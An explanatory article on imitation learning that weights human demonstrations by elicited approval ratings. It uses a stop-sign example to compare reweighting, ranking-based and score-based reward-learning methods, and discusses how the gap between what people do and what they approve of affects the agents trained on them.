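# Reweighting human demonstrations by elicited approval ratings

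## Demonstrations, approval ratings and the two kinds of social norm

One way to build an artificial agent is to record people doing a task and train the agent to do as they did. A self-driving car can learn from recordings of drivers, and a chatbot can learn from text that people wrote. Each recorded example is a demonstration, and researchers call training on demonstrations imitation learning. Its weakness is that people do plenty of things they themselves condemn, and the agent learns to do those things too, about as often as people do them.

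One proposed remedy is for designers to ask people to judge the recorded behaviour, with a number or a good/bad label, and use these approval ratings to decide how much each demonstration counts in training. Demonstrations with good ratings count for more, while those with bad ratings count for less, or even against the behaviour they show.

In an invented example, 70% of the drivers recorded at a stop sign at a quiet junction roll through slowly and 30% come to a full stop. Raters watch the recordings and score them from 0 (complete disapproval) to 1 (complete approval), giving rolling an average of 0.3 and stopping 0.9. These numbers are plausible, though 30% is, if anything, high for full stops. *Stop Sign Compliance*, a compilation of traffic research, quotes a 1988 study by McKelvie and Schamer in which compliance fell to 15% when no other vehicles were around.

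### Learning from what people do

An agent's policy is its rule for picking an action in each situation, usually by giving each possible action a probability. A reward function assigns a number to each situation or action, and training pushes the agent to get the highest total it can. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function and the agent finds a good policy by trial and error. For the stop sign, the designer would have to decide in advance how many points a full stop is worth against a few seconds of delay, then do the same for cyclists, puddles, funeral processions and so on. Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) point out in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* that an open world holds endless undesirable outcomes, so nobody can list them all. Demonstrations are attractive because they don't require such a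 list.

The plainest form of imitation learning is behavioural cloning. It treats the recordings as a prediction problem: given the situation, what did the person do? Training adjusts the policy to maximise the total log-probability that it assigns to the demonstrated actions. Write p for the probability that the policy rolls through the stop sign. The average score per recorded driver is then

0.7 log p + 0.3 log(1 − p).

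The slope of this expression is 0.7/p − 0.3/(1 − p), which equals zero at p = 0.7. So a model trained by plain imitation rolls through 70% of the time.

The method is working as designed. As *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) explains, cloning with this objective amounts to maximum likelihood estimation of the demonstrator's behaviour, which means it picks the policy under which the recorded behaviour would have been most probable. If the demonstrator's policy is among those the agent could learn, then with enough data the agent's behaviour converges on the demonstrator's. This is desirable when the demonstrator is an excellent surgeon, but an agent that clones the average driver at a quiet junction will learn to make rolling stops, and more recordings will only bring the figure closer to 70%.

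Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that would explain the recordings, and the designers can then train a policy on that function. This inference requires an assumption about how people choose. A common one is that they take each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, so better actions are more likely but mistakes happen. Applied to the stop sign alone, this assumption gives rolling through a higher reward than stopping, by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. An agent that maximises the inferred reward will then roll through every time, which is worse than the clone.

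In practice, IRL would be run on recordings from many situations, not just one junction. It might then recover something more useful, such as a trade-off between time and safety, which could carry over to junctions where rolling is dangerous. But it would still treat frequent behaviour as evidence of valued behaviour. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, object that IRL, without further enrichment, cannot separate actions that benefit the person acting from actions that benefit the community. For example, rolling through a stop sign saves the driver a few seconds, while other people bear much of the risk.

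### What people do and what they approve of

In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, the social psychologists Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) distinguished the descriptive norm, which is what most people do, from the injunctive norm, which is what people approve or disapprove of. They noted that the two are easy to confuse because what people approve of is often also what they typically do. This overlap is why copying others usually works. They summarized the reasoning as "If everyone is doing it, it must be a sensible thing to do", and a visitor who follows it in a foreign country will mostly get by. Imitation learning doesn't distinguish the two norms, so it depends on the same overlap and fails when what people typically do differs from what they approve of.

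Their own experiments concerned littering. In one, 139 hospital visitors returned to the car park to find a large handbill under the windscreen wiper and no bin in sight. The experimenters had strewn the floor with wrappers, cups and cigarette butts for some visitors and cleaned it for the others. On the dirty floor, 41% of drivers threw the handbill down, compared with 11% on the clean floor. Cialdini and his co-authors took the norm against littering to be strong and widespread in society, and there is no reason to think that drivers on the two floors held different opinions about it. Yet an agent cloned from drivers on the dirty floor would litter nearly four times as often as one cloned from drivers on the clean floor.

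A later experiment in the same series kept the amount of litter constant but either left it scattered or swept it into three piles, which suggested that someone disapproved of littering. Among visitors who had just seen a stranger drop a handbill, which drew their attention to the floor, 45% littered when the rubbish was scattered and 18% when it was in piles. *The Transsituational Influence of Social Norms*, a follow-up, found that focusing people on the injunctive norm reduced littering in both clean and dirty places, while focusing them on the descriptive norm had a much less general effect.

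Not every detail of this work has held up. In the original studies, a single piece of litter on a clean floor made people litter less. According to FORRT's *Social Norms*, a 2021 replication by Bergquist and colleagues again found that the state of the surroundings mattered, but also that even one piece of litter can lead people to drop their own. The broad distinction between the two kinds of norm still holds. The follow-up gives a reason to prefer approval to frequency as a guide for an agent, since approval seems to carry over better from one setting to another. That reason is modest, because these experiments measured what people did after a reminder, not how they would have rated anything.

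Driving offers plenty of cases where the two norms part. Claims Journal (2015) reported an American survey in which 36% of drivers admitted to running red lights in the previous month and 73% called it completely unacceptable. Those figures add up to 109%, so at least 9% of drivers must have done the thing they condemned. Speeding on residential streets, at 44% and 65%, gives the same minimum. The gap has not closed since. In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index* (2026), a survey of 2,699 US drivers, 93% described texting or emailing at the wheel as very or extremely dangerous, and 28% had sent a message while driving in the past month. By the same arithmetic, at least 21% of drivers did both. (These are shares of people, not of trips. Someone who texted once in a month contributes very little texting to a set of recordings, so a clone would text far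 less than 28% of the time.)

Approval ratings may not be independent of habit. Reporting on the same survey, Zhang and Steinbach (2026) found that roughly half of drivers had gone 15 mph over the limit on a freeway in the past month, and that speeding drew the least social disapproval of all the risky behaviours in the survey. People seem to disapprove less of things that nearly everyone does, so the ratings can reintroduce some of the descriptive norm.

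Malle and colleagues build both kinds of norm into one definition. A norm, for them, is an instruction to act, or not to act, in some context, where enough members of a community follow it and enough of them demand that others follow it. Queuing for coffee is a norm by this definition, but putting milk in it is only a widespread preference, because many people do it and nobody demands it of anyone. A full stop at the quiet junction is an awkward case, because people demand it but most drivers don't comply. Malle and colleagues allow for something like it when they observe that strong demand sometimes persists while compliance declines.

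Recordings alone are a poor guide to what people demand of each other, because people who respect a prohibition usually produce nothing to record. When nobody steals a bag, for example, there is no event to film. Al Nahian and colleagues make the related point that demonstrations do not necessarily capture how important it is *not* to do something. Spontaneous approval and disapproval would help, but people give them unevenly. They scold someone who jumps a queue but don't congratulate the people who wait in it. Asking raters to score every clip avoids this problem, because they also have to score unremarkable behaviour. A driver's routine full stop might then receive a 0.9, when no bystander would have commented on it.

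### What a learner can do with a rating

Suppose the ratings are in hand: 0.3 for rolling, 0.9 for stopping. A learner can use them in three ways.

- **Filtering** drops every demonstration with a rating below some threshold, so that with a threshold of 0.5 only the full stops remain.
- **Reweighting** keeps all the demonstrations and multiplies each one's influence on training by a non-negative weight computed from its rating, so that a rolled stop still pulls the policy towards rolling, only less strongly.
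- **Penalising** trains the agent to move away from disapproved demonstrations, so that a rolled stop pushes the policy towards doing something else.

The alternative to scores is pairwise comparison, in which a rater watches two clips and says only which is better.

Tesla has used something close to filtering on a large scale. According to a passage from Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk, quoted in Greenspun (2023), the company used customers' video to train a neural network to plan its cars' driving, with 10 million frames by early 2023. Human labellers graded the clips. Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do", and the clips that met this standard were used for training. Tesla's *Article 39* page describes the resulting system as imitating "high quality and safe driving from humans".

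Kothari (2023), in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive*, described a live-streamed drive in August 2023 in which the car slowed at a stop sign, crossed the painted line and continued without stopping. It did so even though, according to Musk, Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey the sign because regulators insisted. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said that only 0.5% of people in Tesla's data actually stop at stop signs. Teslarati, citing Isaacson, reported that an official study was examining whether self-driving cars should be allowed to copy human habits that blur the traffic rules, such as creeping at stop signs.

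None of these accounts gives the grades that rolled stops received, so any explanation is a guess. Perhaps the labellers did not mind a smooth, slow roll, which a five-star Uber driver might also do. Perhaps they did mind, but a grade for a whole clip hid one small fault in otherwise good driving. Or, if full stops really made up half a percent of the data, there may have been too few left to learn from, whatever the grades. Only the first explanation concerns what the labellers were judging; the other two concern how training used their judgements.

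### What a rating measures

The meaning of an approval rating, such as 0.3, depends on the question the rater was asked. Capraro and Perc (2021), in *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences*, add personal norms, a person's own standards of right and wrong, to the two social ones. The question "Is this acceptable?" could elicit either the rater's own standards or their view of what others approve of. In experiments that Capraro and Perc review, Krupka and Weber asked people how socially appropriate an action was and paid them if they matched the most common answer, which gives raters a reason to report the group's view accurately. No such payment is possible for personal norms, as Capraro and Perc note, because nobody else can check the answer.

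Even when the question plainly asks for the rater's own view, the rating could reflect any of three things. Stated approval is the rating a person gives under the conditions in which they are asked. Private approval is the rating they would give if nobody could trace it to them. Sincere endorsement is the judgement they would give privately if they knew the relevant facts, and would stand by on reflection.

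Suppose a delivery driver's employer asks her to rate clips of the quiet junction, with her name on the form. She rates rolling through it 0.3, because that is what a careful employee would say. On an anonymous form she would give it 0.6, because she does it every morning and has never seen anyone there. Then she learns that children use the crossing on the way to school and that a hedge hides it from approaching drivers. She thinks it over and settles on 0.1, and she hasn't changed her mind a month later. Her stated approval is 0.3, her private approval is 0.6, and her sincere endorsement is 0.1.

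In her case, the anonymous form would have made the rating a worse guide to what she sincerely endorses, because the pressure to look respectable pushed her towards the view she would have reached with better information. With another rater or another question, the same pressure could push the other way. So anonymity removes one distortion but does not guarantee sincere endorsement. Although researchers have measured gaps between stated and private approval, those gaps do not show which is the better training signal.

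Anyone who wants to train an agent on approval ratings therefore needs to know how the method uses a rating and how closely that rating matches what the rater would sincerely endorse. If a rolled stop is rated 0.3, the method might remove it from training, reduce its influence, or treat the rating as a reason to stop. Both matter, because a method that follows the ratings faithfully will also reproduce their errors, and the car will still roll through the junction if the training rule responds too weakly to a sincere 0.3.

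## Weighting demonstrations by a score: confidence-weighted imitation learning

Reweighting requires a rule for turning scores into weights. Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019) derived one from probability theory in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*. In *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Wang, Du and Xu (2023) credit them with being the first to investigate weighting in imitation learning. Much of the later work still uses weights but obtains them in other ways.

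Wu and colleagues were concerned with skill, not social norms. In their example, an NBA game has 14.3 turnovers on average, so an agent that copies game footage will also learn to lose the ball. A fan who could never play in the league can still recognise good play, so scoring imperfect demonstrations may be easier than collecting perfect ones. Wu and colleagues define this confidence score as the probability that the behaviour came from an optimal policy. Their derivation depends on that definition, which an approval rating doesn't satisfy.

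### Why the weight is r(x)/α

At a single junction it is enough to count how often drivers roll and how often they stop. Over a whole drive, each action also affects which situations the driver meets next, so Wu and colleagues need a description of behaviour that covers both. They write x for a state-action pair, which is a situation s together with an action a. The occupancy measure of a policy is a number for each pair:

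ρ(s, a) = π(a|s) × [Pr(s₀ = s) + γ Pr(s₁ = s) + γ² Pr(s₂ = s) + …]

π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in situation s, and Pr(s₁ = s) is the probability that the agent is in situation s after one step. The discount factor γ, which was 0.995 in the experiments, makes later steps count for slightly less. Multiplying by 1 − γ makes the values add up to 1, giving a probability distribution p(x) over situation-action pairs. Each occupancy measure belongs to only one policy, so an agent that reproduces a good policy's distribution has learned that policy.

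Now suppose that a fraction α of the recorded pairs came from an optimal policy and the rest came from worse ones. The recordings as a whole then have the distribution

p(x) = α p_opt(x) + (1 − α) p_non(x).

The score r(x) is the probability that a pair came from the optimal policy, given that the pair is x. By Bayes' rule, this is the optimal policy's share of all the pairs that look like x:

r(x) = α p_opt(x) / p(x), and therefore p_opt(x) = (r(x)/α) p(x).

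So if each recorded pair gets the weight r(x)/α, the weighted recordings have the same distribution as the optimal policy's behaviour. The average of r(x) over the recordings is α, so the weights average 1 and the designer can estimate α by averaging the scores.

In the stop sign example, suppose a third of the recordings come from careful drivers, who roll through 10% of the time, and everyone else always rolls. Overall, 70% of drivers roll, as before. Every full stop came from a careful driver, so its score is 1. Careful drivers account for only one in 21 of the rolled stops, so a rolled stop scores about 0.048. Dividing by α = 1/3 gives weights of 3 for stopping and 1/7 for rolling. The weighted share of rolling is then 0.7 × 1/7, or 10%, which matches the careful drivers' rate.

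### Two methods for when scores are scarce

Scoring every pair would be expensive, so Wu and colleagues assume that people score only some of them. Both of their methods build on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016. GAIL alternates between training two models. A discriminator learns to distinguish the agent's state-action pairs from the demonstrators', and the agent earns reward for pairs that the discriminator classifies as demonstrations. In theory, the agent's distribution of state-action pairs eventually matches the demonstrators', including their bad behaviour.

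Two-step importance weighting imitation learning (2IWIL) changes the demonstrators' side of this contest:

1. Average the available scores to estimate α.
2. Train a classifier to predict scores. A pair with a score of 0.3 counts as 0.3 of a good example and 0.7 of a bad one. The unscored pairs also enter the formula, where they make the estimate less variable.
3. Use the classifier to fill in scores for the unscored pairs.
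4. Run GAIL with each demonstration weighted by r(x)/α when training the discriminator.

The classifier has to output usable probabilities, because step 4 multiplies by them, so sorting good pairs from bad is not enough. Wu and colleagues therefore allow the logistic loss but rule out the hinge loss, whose outputs don't convert to probabilities.

Their other method, IC-GAIL (the IC is for imperfect demonstration and confidence), leaves the demonstrations as they are and changes the agent's side. It mixes the agent's behaviour with bad behaviour in the same proportions as the recordings:

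p′(x) = α p_agent(x) + (1 − α) p_non(x)

Training then pushes this mixture to match p(x). Both distributions contain the same bad behaviour in the same proportion, so they can match only if the agent's part equals the optimal part. The method has no separate sample of bad behaviour to mix in, but it can use the scored pairs instead, with weights proportional to 1 − r(x).

In 2IWIL, mistakes in the predicted scores carry over into the imitation step. IC-GAIL skips the prediction but learns more slowly, because the agent supplies only a fraction α of the mixture. When α is small, the agent's behaviour hardly affects the reward. Wu and colleagues suggest that 2IWIL's faster learning would make it preferable where interaction with the environment is limited.

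To speed up IC-GAIL, Wu and colleagues raised the agent's share of the mixture to 0.7 in every task, although only about a third of their data was optimal. An agent that matched this altered mixture perfectly would, by the formula above, behave optimally only about 48% of the time, with the rest of its behavior drawn from the bad policies. They acknowledge that the change biases the objective, yet they report that IC-GAIL still reached near-optimal policies in four tasks, which their theorem can't fully explain.

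### Experiments without human raters

The tests used five tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which simple bodies learn to run, hop or swim. For each task, Wu and colleagues trained an optimal policy and saved two intermediate versions during training. The three policies contributed equal numbers of pairs, and a random 20% of the pairs received scores. HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, had 500 scored pairs and 2,000 unscored ones, while Hopper, a one-legged jumper, had only 4 scored and 16 unscored. Each experiment ran with five random seeds, and results were scaled so that 0 matches a random policy and 1 matches the optimal one.

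There were three baselines:

- GAIL on all the pairs, with no weights
- GAIL on the scored pairs only, with no weights
- GAIL on the scored pairs only, with weights of r(x)/α

The weighted version beat the unweighted one in every task when both used only the scored pairs. This is the cleanest evidence for weighting, since the two runs differ only in the weights. 2IWIL and IC-GAIL, which also used the unscored pairs, outperformed all three baselines by a large margin overall, and their results improved as Wu and colleagues added more unscored data.

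The new methods improved on the baselines by less in Walker2d, a two-legged walker, than in the other tasks. The weighted baseline levelled off at about 0.2 there, compared with at least 0.4 in the other tasks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the scores held too little information in this task. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, for instance by scoring more pairs.

In these experiments, Wu and colleagues used scores from a classifier they had already trained on the demonstration data, in place of ratings from human labellers. This substitution favours the method, because the classifier was built to estimate exactly the r(x) that the derivation requires. A person who watches one clip cannot know what fraction of similar clips came from a good policy.

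To test the effect of wrong scores, Wu and colleagues added Gaussian noise (random error that is as likely to raise a score as to lower it) to the scores for Ant, a four-legged runner. Both methods held up well, which they took as a sign that the methods are robust enough for human labellers. But the result only supports robustness to independent errors that average zero, which tend to cancel across many pairs. The experiments never tested a bias shared by all raters, which would not cancel however many raters there were.

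Later comparisons have not filled the gap. When Wang and colleagues retested 2IWIL and IC-GAIL in 2023, they used the normalised reward of each saved policy as the confidence score. Both methods did clearly better than methods that learn from rankings, and on Ant and Walker2d 2IWIL was only slightly behind Wang and colleagues' own new method. They also warned that different annotators may disagree about how good a demonstration is. Because the scores in their test were computed from reward, they did not include this kind of disagreement.

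### Approval ratings as weights

If we use the raters' scores of 0.3 for a rolled stop and 0.9 for a full stop in place of r(x), weighted behavioural cloning gives rolled stops a total weight of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and full stops 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The agent then rolls through with probability 0.21/0.48, or 43.75%, even though the raters scored a full stop three times as high as a rolled one. Dividing both weights by α doesn't change this probability, because α cancels.

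The recordings contain seven rolled stops for every three full ones, so weighting full stops three times as heavily only changes the odds of rolling from 7:3 to 7:9. The rarer the approved behaviour, the less the weighting helps. Tesla's Elluswamy said that only 0.5% of drivers in the company's data come to a full stop. At that rate, the same invented ratings would reduce rolling from 99.5% to about 98.5%.

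The derivation is sound, but an approval rating is not the probability that r(x) stands for. In the example of careful drivers above, the correct score for a rolled stop was 0.048, less than a sixth of the raters' 0.3. The correct score also depends on how many people misbehave. If the number of careless drivers doubled, careful drivers would account for a smaller share of the rolled stops, and r(x) would fall to about 0.024. This drop keeps the extra rolled stops from outweighing the full ones. Nothing makes an approval rating fall when a behaviour becomes more common, and it may even rise as raters get used to the behaviour.

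A designer could correct for frequency by dividing each rating by how common the action is. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) mentions a related correction in earlier work, a term that counteracts bias towards frequently occurring data. At the stop sign, dividing by frequency gives a policy that picks actions in proportion to their ratings, 0.3 to 0.9, so the car rolls through 25% of the time. This is better but still odd, because someone who rates rolling 0.3 presumably means that drivers mostly shouldn't do it, not that they should do it a quarter of the time.

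Another option is to exaggerate the differences between ratings by raising them to a power. Squaring them gives weights of 0.09 and 0.81, which cuts rolling to about 21%. Getting it below 5% would take a power of about 3.5, or about 7.5 if only 0.5% of drivers stopped. The right power depends on how common the bad behaviour is, so no single power will suit every junction. Filtering avoids that problem but leaves few demonstrations to learn from where few drivers stop.

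These numbers also show why the noise test is less reassuring than it looks. If individual ratings of rolled stops scatter randomly around 0.3, their total weight stays about the same and the car still rolls 43.75% of the time. If every rater adds 0.2 because rolling seems normal, the car rolls about 56% of the time. With squared weights, even random errors matter, because a rating that is too high adds more weight than an equally large error in the other direction removes. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 0.2, squared weights would give about 26% rolling instead of 21%.

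Common behaviour can also dominate when nobody supplies scores. Wang and colleagues tested a method called BCND, which computes its weights from the agent's own policy, so that demonstrations the agent already tends to follow count for more. On Ant, it beat ordinary cloning when half the demonstrations were optimal but did worse once fewer than a quarter were. They explain that the weights are likely to drift towards suboptimal behaviour when it is in the majority. In the stop sign example, only 30% of drivers stop, so a learner using this method would probably shift further towards rolling through.

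### Learning the weights from rankings

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2021) argue in *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* that confidence scores assigned by people are hard to obtain, and that a careful rater may score the same demonstration lower than an optimistic one. Their method, CAIL, requires people only to rank a few trajectories (complete runs through a task), and it computes the weights automatically.

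CAIL does this in a loop, starting with initial weights. It takes a training step on the weighted demonstrations, using a form of adversarial imitation that also produces a reward function. It then checks whether this reward function puts the ranked trajectories in the right order. If not, it calculates how a small change in each weight would have altered the training step, and adjusts the weights to reduce the ordering mistakes. Then it trains again with the new weights. Zhang and colleagues prove that the ordering loss never increases, provided that the model updates that improve the imitation and those that improve the ordering have similar enough directions.

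This avoids treating an approval rating as a probability, because the weights are chosen to make the resulting policy do well. A strict rater and a lenient one would probably both rank a full stop above a rolled one, even if their scores were very different. But a ranking doesn't show how much better the full stop is. In CAIL, the ordering loss disappears once the learned reward places full stops above rolled ones by more than a negligible amount, and after that the ranking doesn't push the car to stop every time.

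Zhang and colleagues tested CAIL on two MuJoCo tasks (Reacher and Ant), a simulated robot arm, and a real robot arm, with rankings for 5% of the trajectories. CAIL achieved the highest return in all four. Its lead over the closest competitor was statistically significant for Reacher (p = 0.000005) and the real arm (p = 0.02), but not for Ant (p = 0.14) or the simulated arm (p = 0.10). 2IWIL was the closest competitor on both Ant and the simulated arm. When the researchers removed the optimal demonstrations from Ant, CAIL's lead over 2IWIL became significant (p = 0.007).

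The comparison put 2IWIL at a disadvantage because it requires scores and only rankings were available. Zhang and colleagues converted the rankings into evenly spaced scores, from 0 for the worst trajectory to 1 for the best, and they suggest that the inaccuracy of these scores hurt its performance. Human raters using a five-point form might well space their scores in a similar way. The experiment therefore gives some evidence of how 2IWIL performs when scores have the right order but the wrong sizes. It lost some performance but still came second in two of the four tasks. The rankings were based on the true returns, so these data also contained no human opinions.

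### Aiming for what the demonstrator would accept

A learner can also aim for acceptable behaviour without eliciting any scores. Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, start from Herbert Simon's theory that people facing hard decisions settle for something good enough instead of searching for the best. On this view, a demonstration is behaviour that the demonstrator found acceptable, meaning that it met some threshold on the demonstrator's own measure of quality. The learner knows neither the measure nor the threshold.

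The learner is given a list of cost features, which are quantities that are better when lower. In a lunar lander game, where the agent lands a spacecraft on a pad, these include the distance from the pad and the speed of rotation. If the agent does better than the demonstration on every feature, its total cost is lower however the demonstrator weighs them, so the demonstrator must find its behaviour acceptable too. Training therefore minimises what Shah and colleagues call subdominance, which measures how far the agent is from beating the demonstration by a set margin on each feature. Features on which the agent already does so contribute zero. Poor demonstrations are easy to beat, so they soon stop influencing training, and the agent learns mainly from the good ones.

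With 100 lunar lander demonstrations by non-expert human players, the online version of the method achieved an average return of 193, compared with 173 for the players. Behavioural cloning averaged −75, and the other baselines did worse. The acceptability results, which came from simulated demonstrators, are more mixed. Shah and colleagues measured how often an agent was guaranteed to be acceptable, relative to a randomly chosen demonstration. On lunar lander, their best variant scored 2.24 and no baseline scored above 0.02. But on Hopper, GAIL scored 6.40 against 1.63 for their best variant, and on a walking task, plain cloning scored 8.73 against 2.15 for their best variant.

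One variant does use coarse ratings, learning its own cost features from preferences with two levels, acceptable and not acceptable. It had the highest return of any method on the walking task but did very badly on lunar lander, averaging a return of −487 on the human demonstrations.

"Acceptable" here is calculated from cost features, and nobody asked the players whether they would accept the agent's landings. A more basic problem for social norms is that the method targets the demonstrator's approval. A driver who rolls through a stop sign presumably accepts doing so, and the people who object are mostly not the ones driving. If the cost features are delay and speed at the line, a full stop is safer but slower, so it does not beat the rolled stop on every feature and carries no guarantee of acceptability.

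### Where real human scores have gone

Robotics researchers have since collected many real scores, but mostly for purposes other than setting the weights in Wu and colleagues' formula. In *IMBench* (2026), a benchmark for robotic manipulation, a human annotator rates each recorded episode from 1 to 5 to filter out episodes that aren't good enough for the next stage. *Eval-Actions* (2026) has ten expert annotators score each episode from 1 to 10 for success, smoothness, visible collisions and efficiency, then uses the averages to train and test automatic evaluators. In *FLORA* (2026), annotators label stretches within an episode, and a model learns from the labels to score the quality of a robot's actions moment by moment. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) collected 159 human ratings of clips from Reacher and 115 from Hopper, and used them to learn a reward function.

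Researchers who weight demonstrations tend to compute the weights automatically. *Good in Bad (GiB)* (2026) calls weighting state-action pairs a common strategy for imperfect demonstrations, and describes a network that learns the weights from the demonstrations. *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining* (2026), a study of models that turn images and instructions into robot actions, computes an episode's quality from how steadily it progresses on the task. Three people marked unproductive intervals in 50 demonstrations, but the study used their marks only to check the computed scores.

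*Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026) found that automatic scorers that examine only a robot's actions miss the structural defects that make imitation worse. It frames the issue as whether a score identifies harmful demonstrations or merely unusual ones. This distinction is crucial for social norms, because drivers who stop at a quiet junction are unusual but not harmful.

The human scores also differ somewhat from approval ratings because they measure competence, in the form of smoothness, collisions and efficiency. A driver can roll through a stop sign and still do well on all three. Ten experts scoring against shared written criteria are also likely to agree more than ten members of the public judging whether rolling through the sign is acceptable.

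Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, come closest to recovering Wu and colleagues' r(x), with almost no human input. They assume that every demonstrator mixes the same good behaviour with the same bad behaviour, in different and unknown proportions. They train a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each state-action pair. If a pair comes disproportionately from certain demonstrators, that helps indicate whether it belongs to the good or the bad behaviour. The method alternates between estimating the demonstrators' proportions and estimating each pair's score. In tests where each demonstrator behaved optimally only 5% to 15% of the time, the agents did about as well as agents trained on the optimal demonstrations alone.

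Even so, we can't tell from the recordings alone which kind of behaviour is good, because swapping the labels "good" and "bad" would explain the data equally well. Pan and colleagues therefore ask an expert about at least one pair to determine which label is which. At the junction, their method might separate drivers who usually stop from those who usually roll, as long as drivers differ enough in their habits, but somebody would still have to say that people approve of stopping.

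## Learning a reward function from scores and from good/bad feedback

Even when a designer weights the demonstrations, the share of drivers who roll through a stop sign affects how often a car trained to imitate them does the same. In another approach, the expert scores recorded trips, both good and bad, instead of demonstrating. The learner then infers a reward function that would explain the scores and trains a policy to maximise it.

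El Asri, Geist and colleagues (2016), in *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this method SBIRL. Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr (2016), in *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories*, analyse nearly the same algorithm under the name DM-IRL. Both build on a 2013 method by El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin. Burchfiel and colleagues compare the judge to a food critic, who doesn't need to be able to cook. The trips can come from anyone, including the learner itself, whereas ordinary IRL needs demonstrators who are close to optimal.

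### Fitting weights to trip scores

The algorithm describes each situation s by a list of numbers φ(s), called its features, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them, w·φ(s). For a whole trip τ, it adds up the features, discounting later steps by γ:

ψ(τ) = φ(s₀) + γ φ(s₁) + γ² φ(s₂) + …

If the judge's score v is the total discounted reward of the trip, then v = w·ψ(τ). The designer has the scores and can compute the feature totals, so linear regression can estimate the weights. It finds the w that minimises

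Σᵢ (vᵢ − w·ψ(τᵢ))²

This example has two features, minutes saved and rolling stops, and ignores discounting. A trip that saves 3 minutes with no rolling stops scores 3, so a saved minute is worth 1. A trip that saves 2 minutes with one rolling stop scores −2. The 2 minutes contribute 2 points, so the rolling stop must contribute −4. Rolling through a sign saves a few seconds, far less than the 4 minutes needed to offset the penalty. A car that maximises this reward therefore stops every time, whereas the weighted clone still rolled through 43.75% of the time.

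Now suppose the recordings contain the second trip a hundred times. The weights stay at 1 and −4, because each repeat adds an equation that they already satisfy. This is the method's main attraction for social norms, because an offence doesn't become more acceptable when more people commit it.

The protection depends on having features that can account for the scores. If the features leave out something the judge cares about, frequency matters again. Suppose the judge is much harsher about rolling stops next to a school, and gives −20 to a trip that saves 2 minutes and includes one. If no feature records schools, the regression gives every rolling stop the same weight. With equal numbers of rolling stops near schools and elsewhere, this weight is −13. With 99 elsewhere for each one near a school, it is −4.18, which barely reflects the judge's strong objection to those near schools.

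With k features, the regression also needs at least k linearly independent trips to have a unique answer. A trip that saves 4 minutes with two rolling stops and scores −4 is the second trip doubled, so the two are not linearly independent. If the judge had scored only these two trips, weights of −1 per minute saved and 0 per rolling stop would fit perfectly, as though the judge disliked arriving early.

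### What the judge has to score

Burchfiel and colleagues state that the score must approximate the sum of the judge's hidden rewards over the trip. A passenger who gives a trip three stars out of five is probably judging its average quality instead, so a trip with twice as many faults over twice the distance would also get three stars. Suppose such a judge also gives the doubled trip in the example −2, rather than −4. If all three trips go into the regression, the penalty for a rolling stop shrinks from 4 to 3.2.

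The position of zero matters too. Suppose the judge adds 5 to every score to avoid negative numbers, so the two original trips get 8 and 3. The trips' order and the gap between them stay the same, but the fitted weights become about 2.67 per minute and −2.33 per rolling stop. A rolling stop is now worth about 53 seconds of saved time instead of 4 minutes. Adding a constant to the regression would absorb this shift, but estimating the constant would take a third trip. Star ratings and scores from 0 to 1 have the same problem, because even a bad trip gets a positive number.

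El Asri and colleagues argue that scoring has an advantage over pairwise comparison because the expert doesn't have to compare every pair of trips, since any trip can be compared with all the others by its score. Such comparisons are valid only if the expert uses the scale in the same way from the first trip to the last.

### How much scoring error the methods tolerate

Both papers claim that the method is robust to errors in the scores, but under different conditions. El Asri and colleagues assume that the judge's errors average zero and that the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features. The squared error in the learned reward then shrinks roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of features and n is the number of scored trips. The constant factor is large if the scored trips hardly vary in some respect. The bound on the policy's loss in performance also multiplies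 the error in the reward by 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 when γ is 0.9.

But if every judge is 2 points too lenient about each rolling stop, the fitted weight will settle at −2, no matter how many trips they score.

Burchfiel and colleagues make no assumption about averages and work with the worst case. They write δ for the largest error in any score and ε for the largest gap between a given score and the score that the fitted weights predict. The policy that is best for the learned reward then falls short of the truly best policy by at most

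2(δ + ε).

If no score is off by more than half a point and the regression fits perfectly, the loss is at most 1 point. A shared bias counts towards δ, so the bound still holds but allows a larger loss.

The bound applies only if the average feature totals of both policies lie in the convex hull of the scored trips, meaning that some weighted average of the trips' totals matches each policy's. If every recorded trip includes at least one rolling stop, a policy that never rolls through a stop lies outside the hull. More generally, the true value of a policy inside the hull is a weighted average of the trips' true scores, so at least one trip must have been as good as the best policy is on average. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an agent that outperforms everyone in its data, although the method can produce one.

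The learner could fill gaps in the data by generating its own trips for the judge, with the most informative mix of features. Burchfiel and colleagues prove that finding a policy with a specified set of average feature totals is strongly NP-hard, which means no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. They show that a method for finding such policies could also solve 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. The result applies only to designing new trips, and fitting the reward is still an ordinary regression. The result also seems to require policies that always take the same action in a given situation. If the policy can randomise, the search becomes a linear program over occupancy measures, which a computer can solve efficiently when it knows how actions lead to new situations. The practical obstacle is therefore probably smaller than the theorem suggests.

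### Tests on satellite images and telephone bookings

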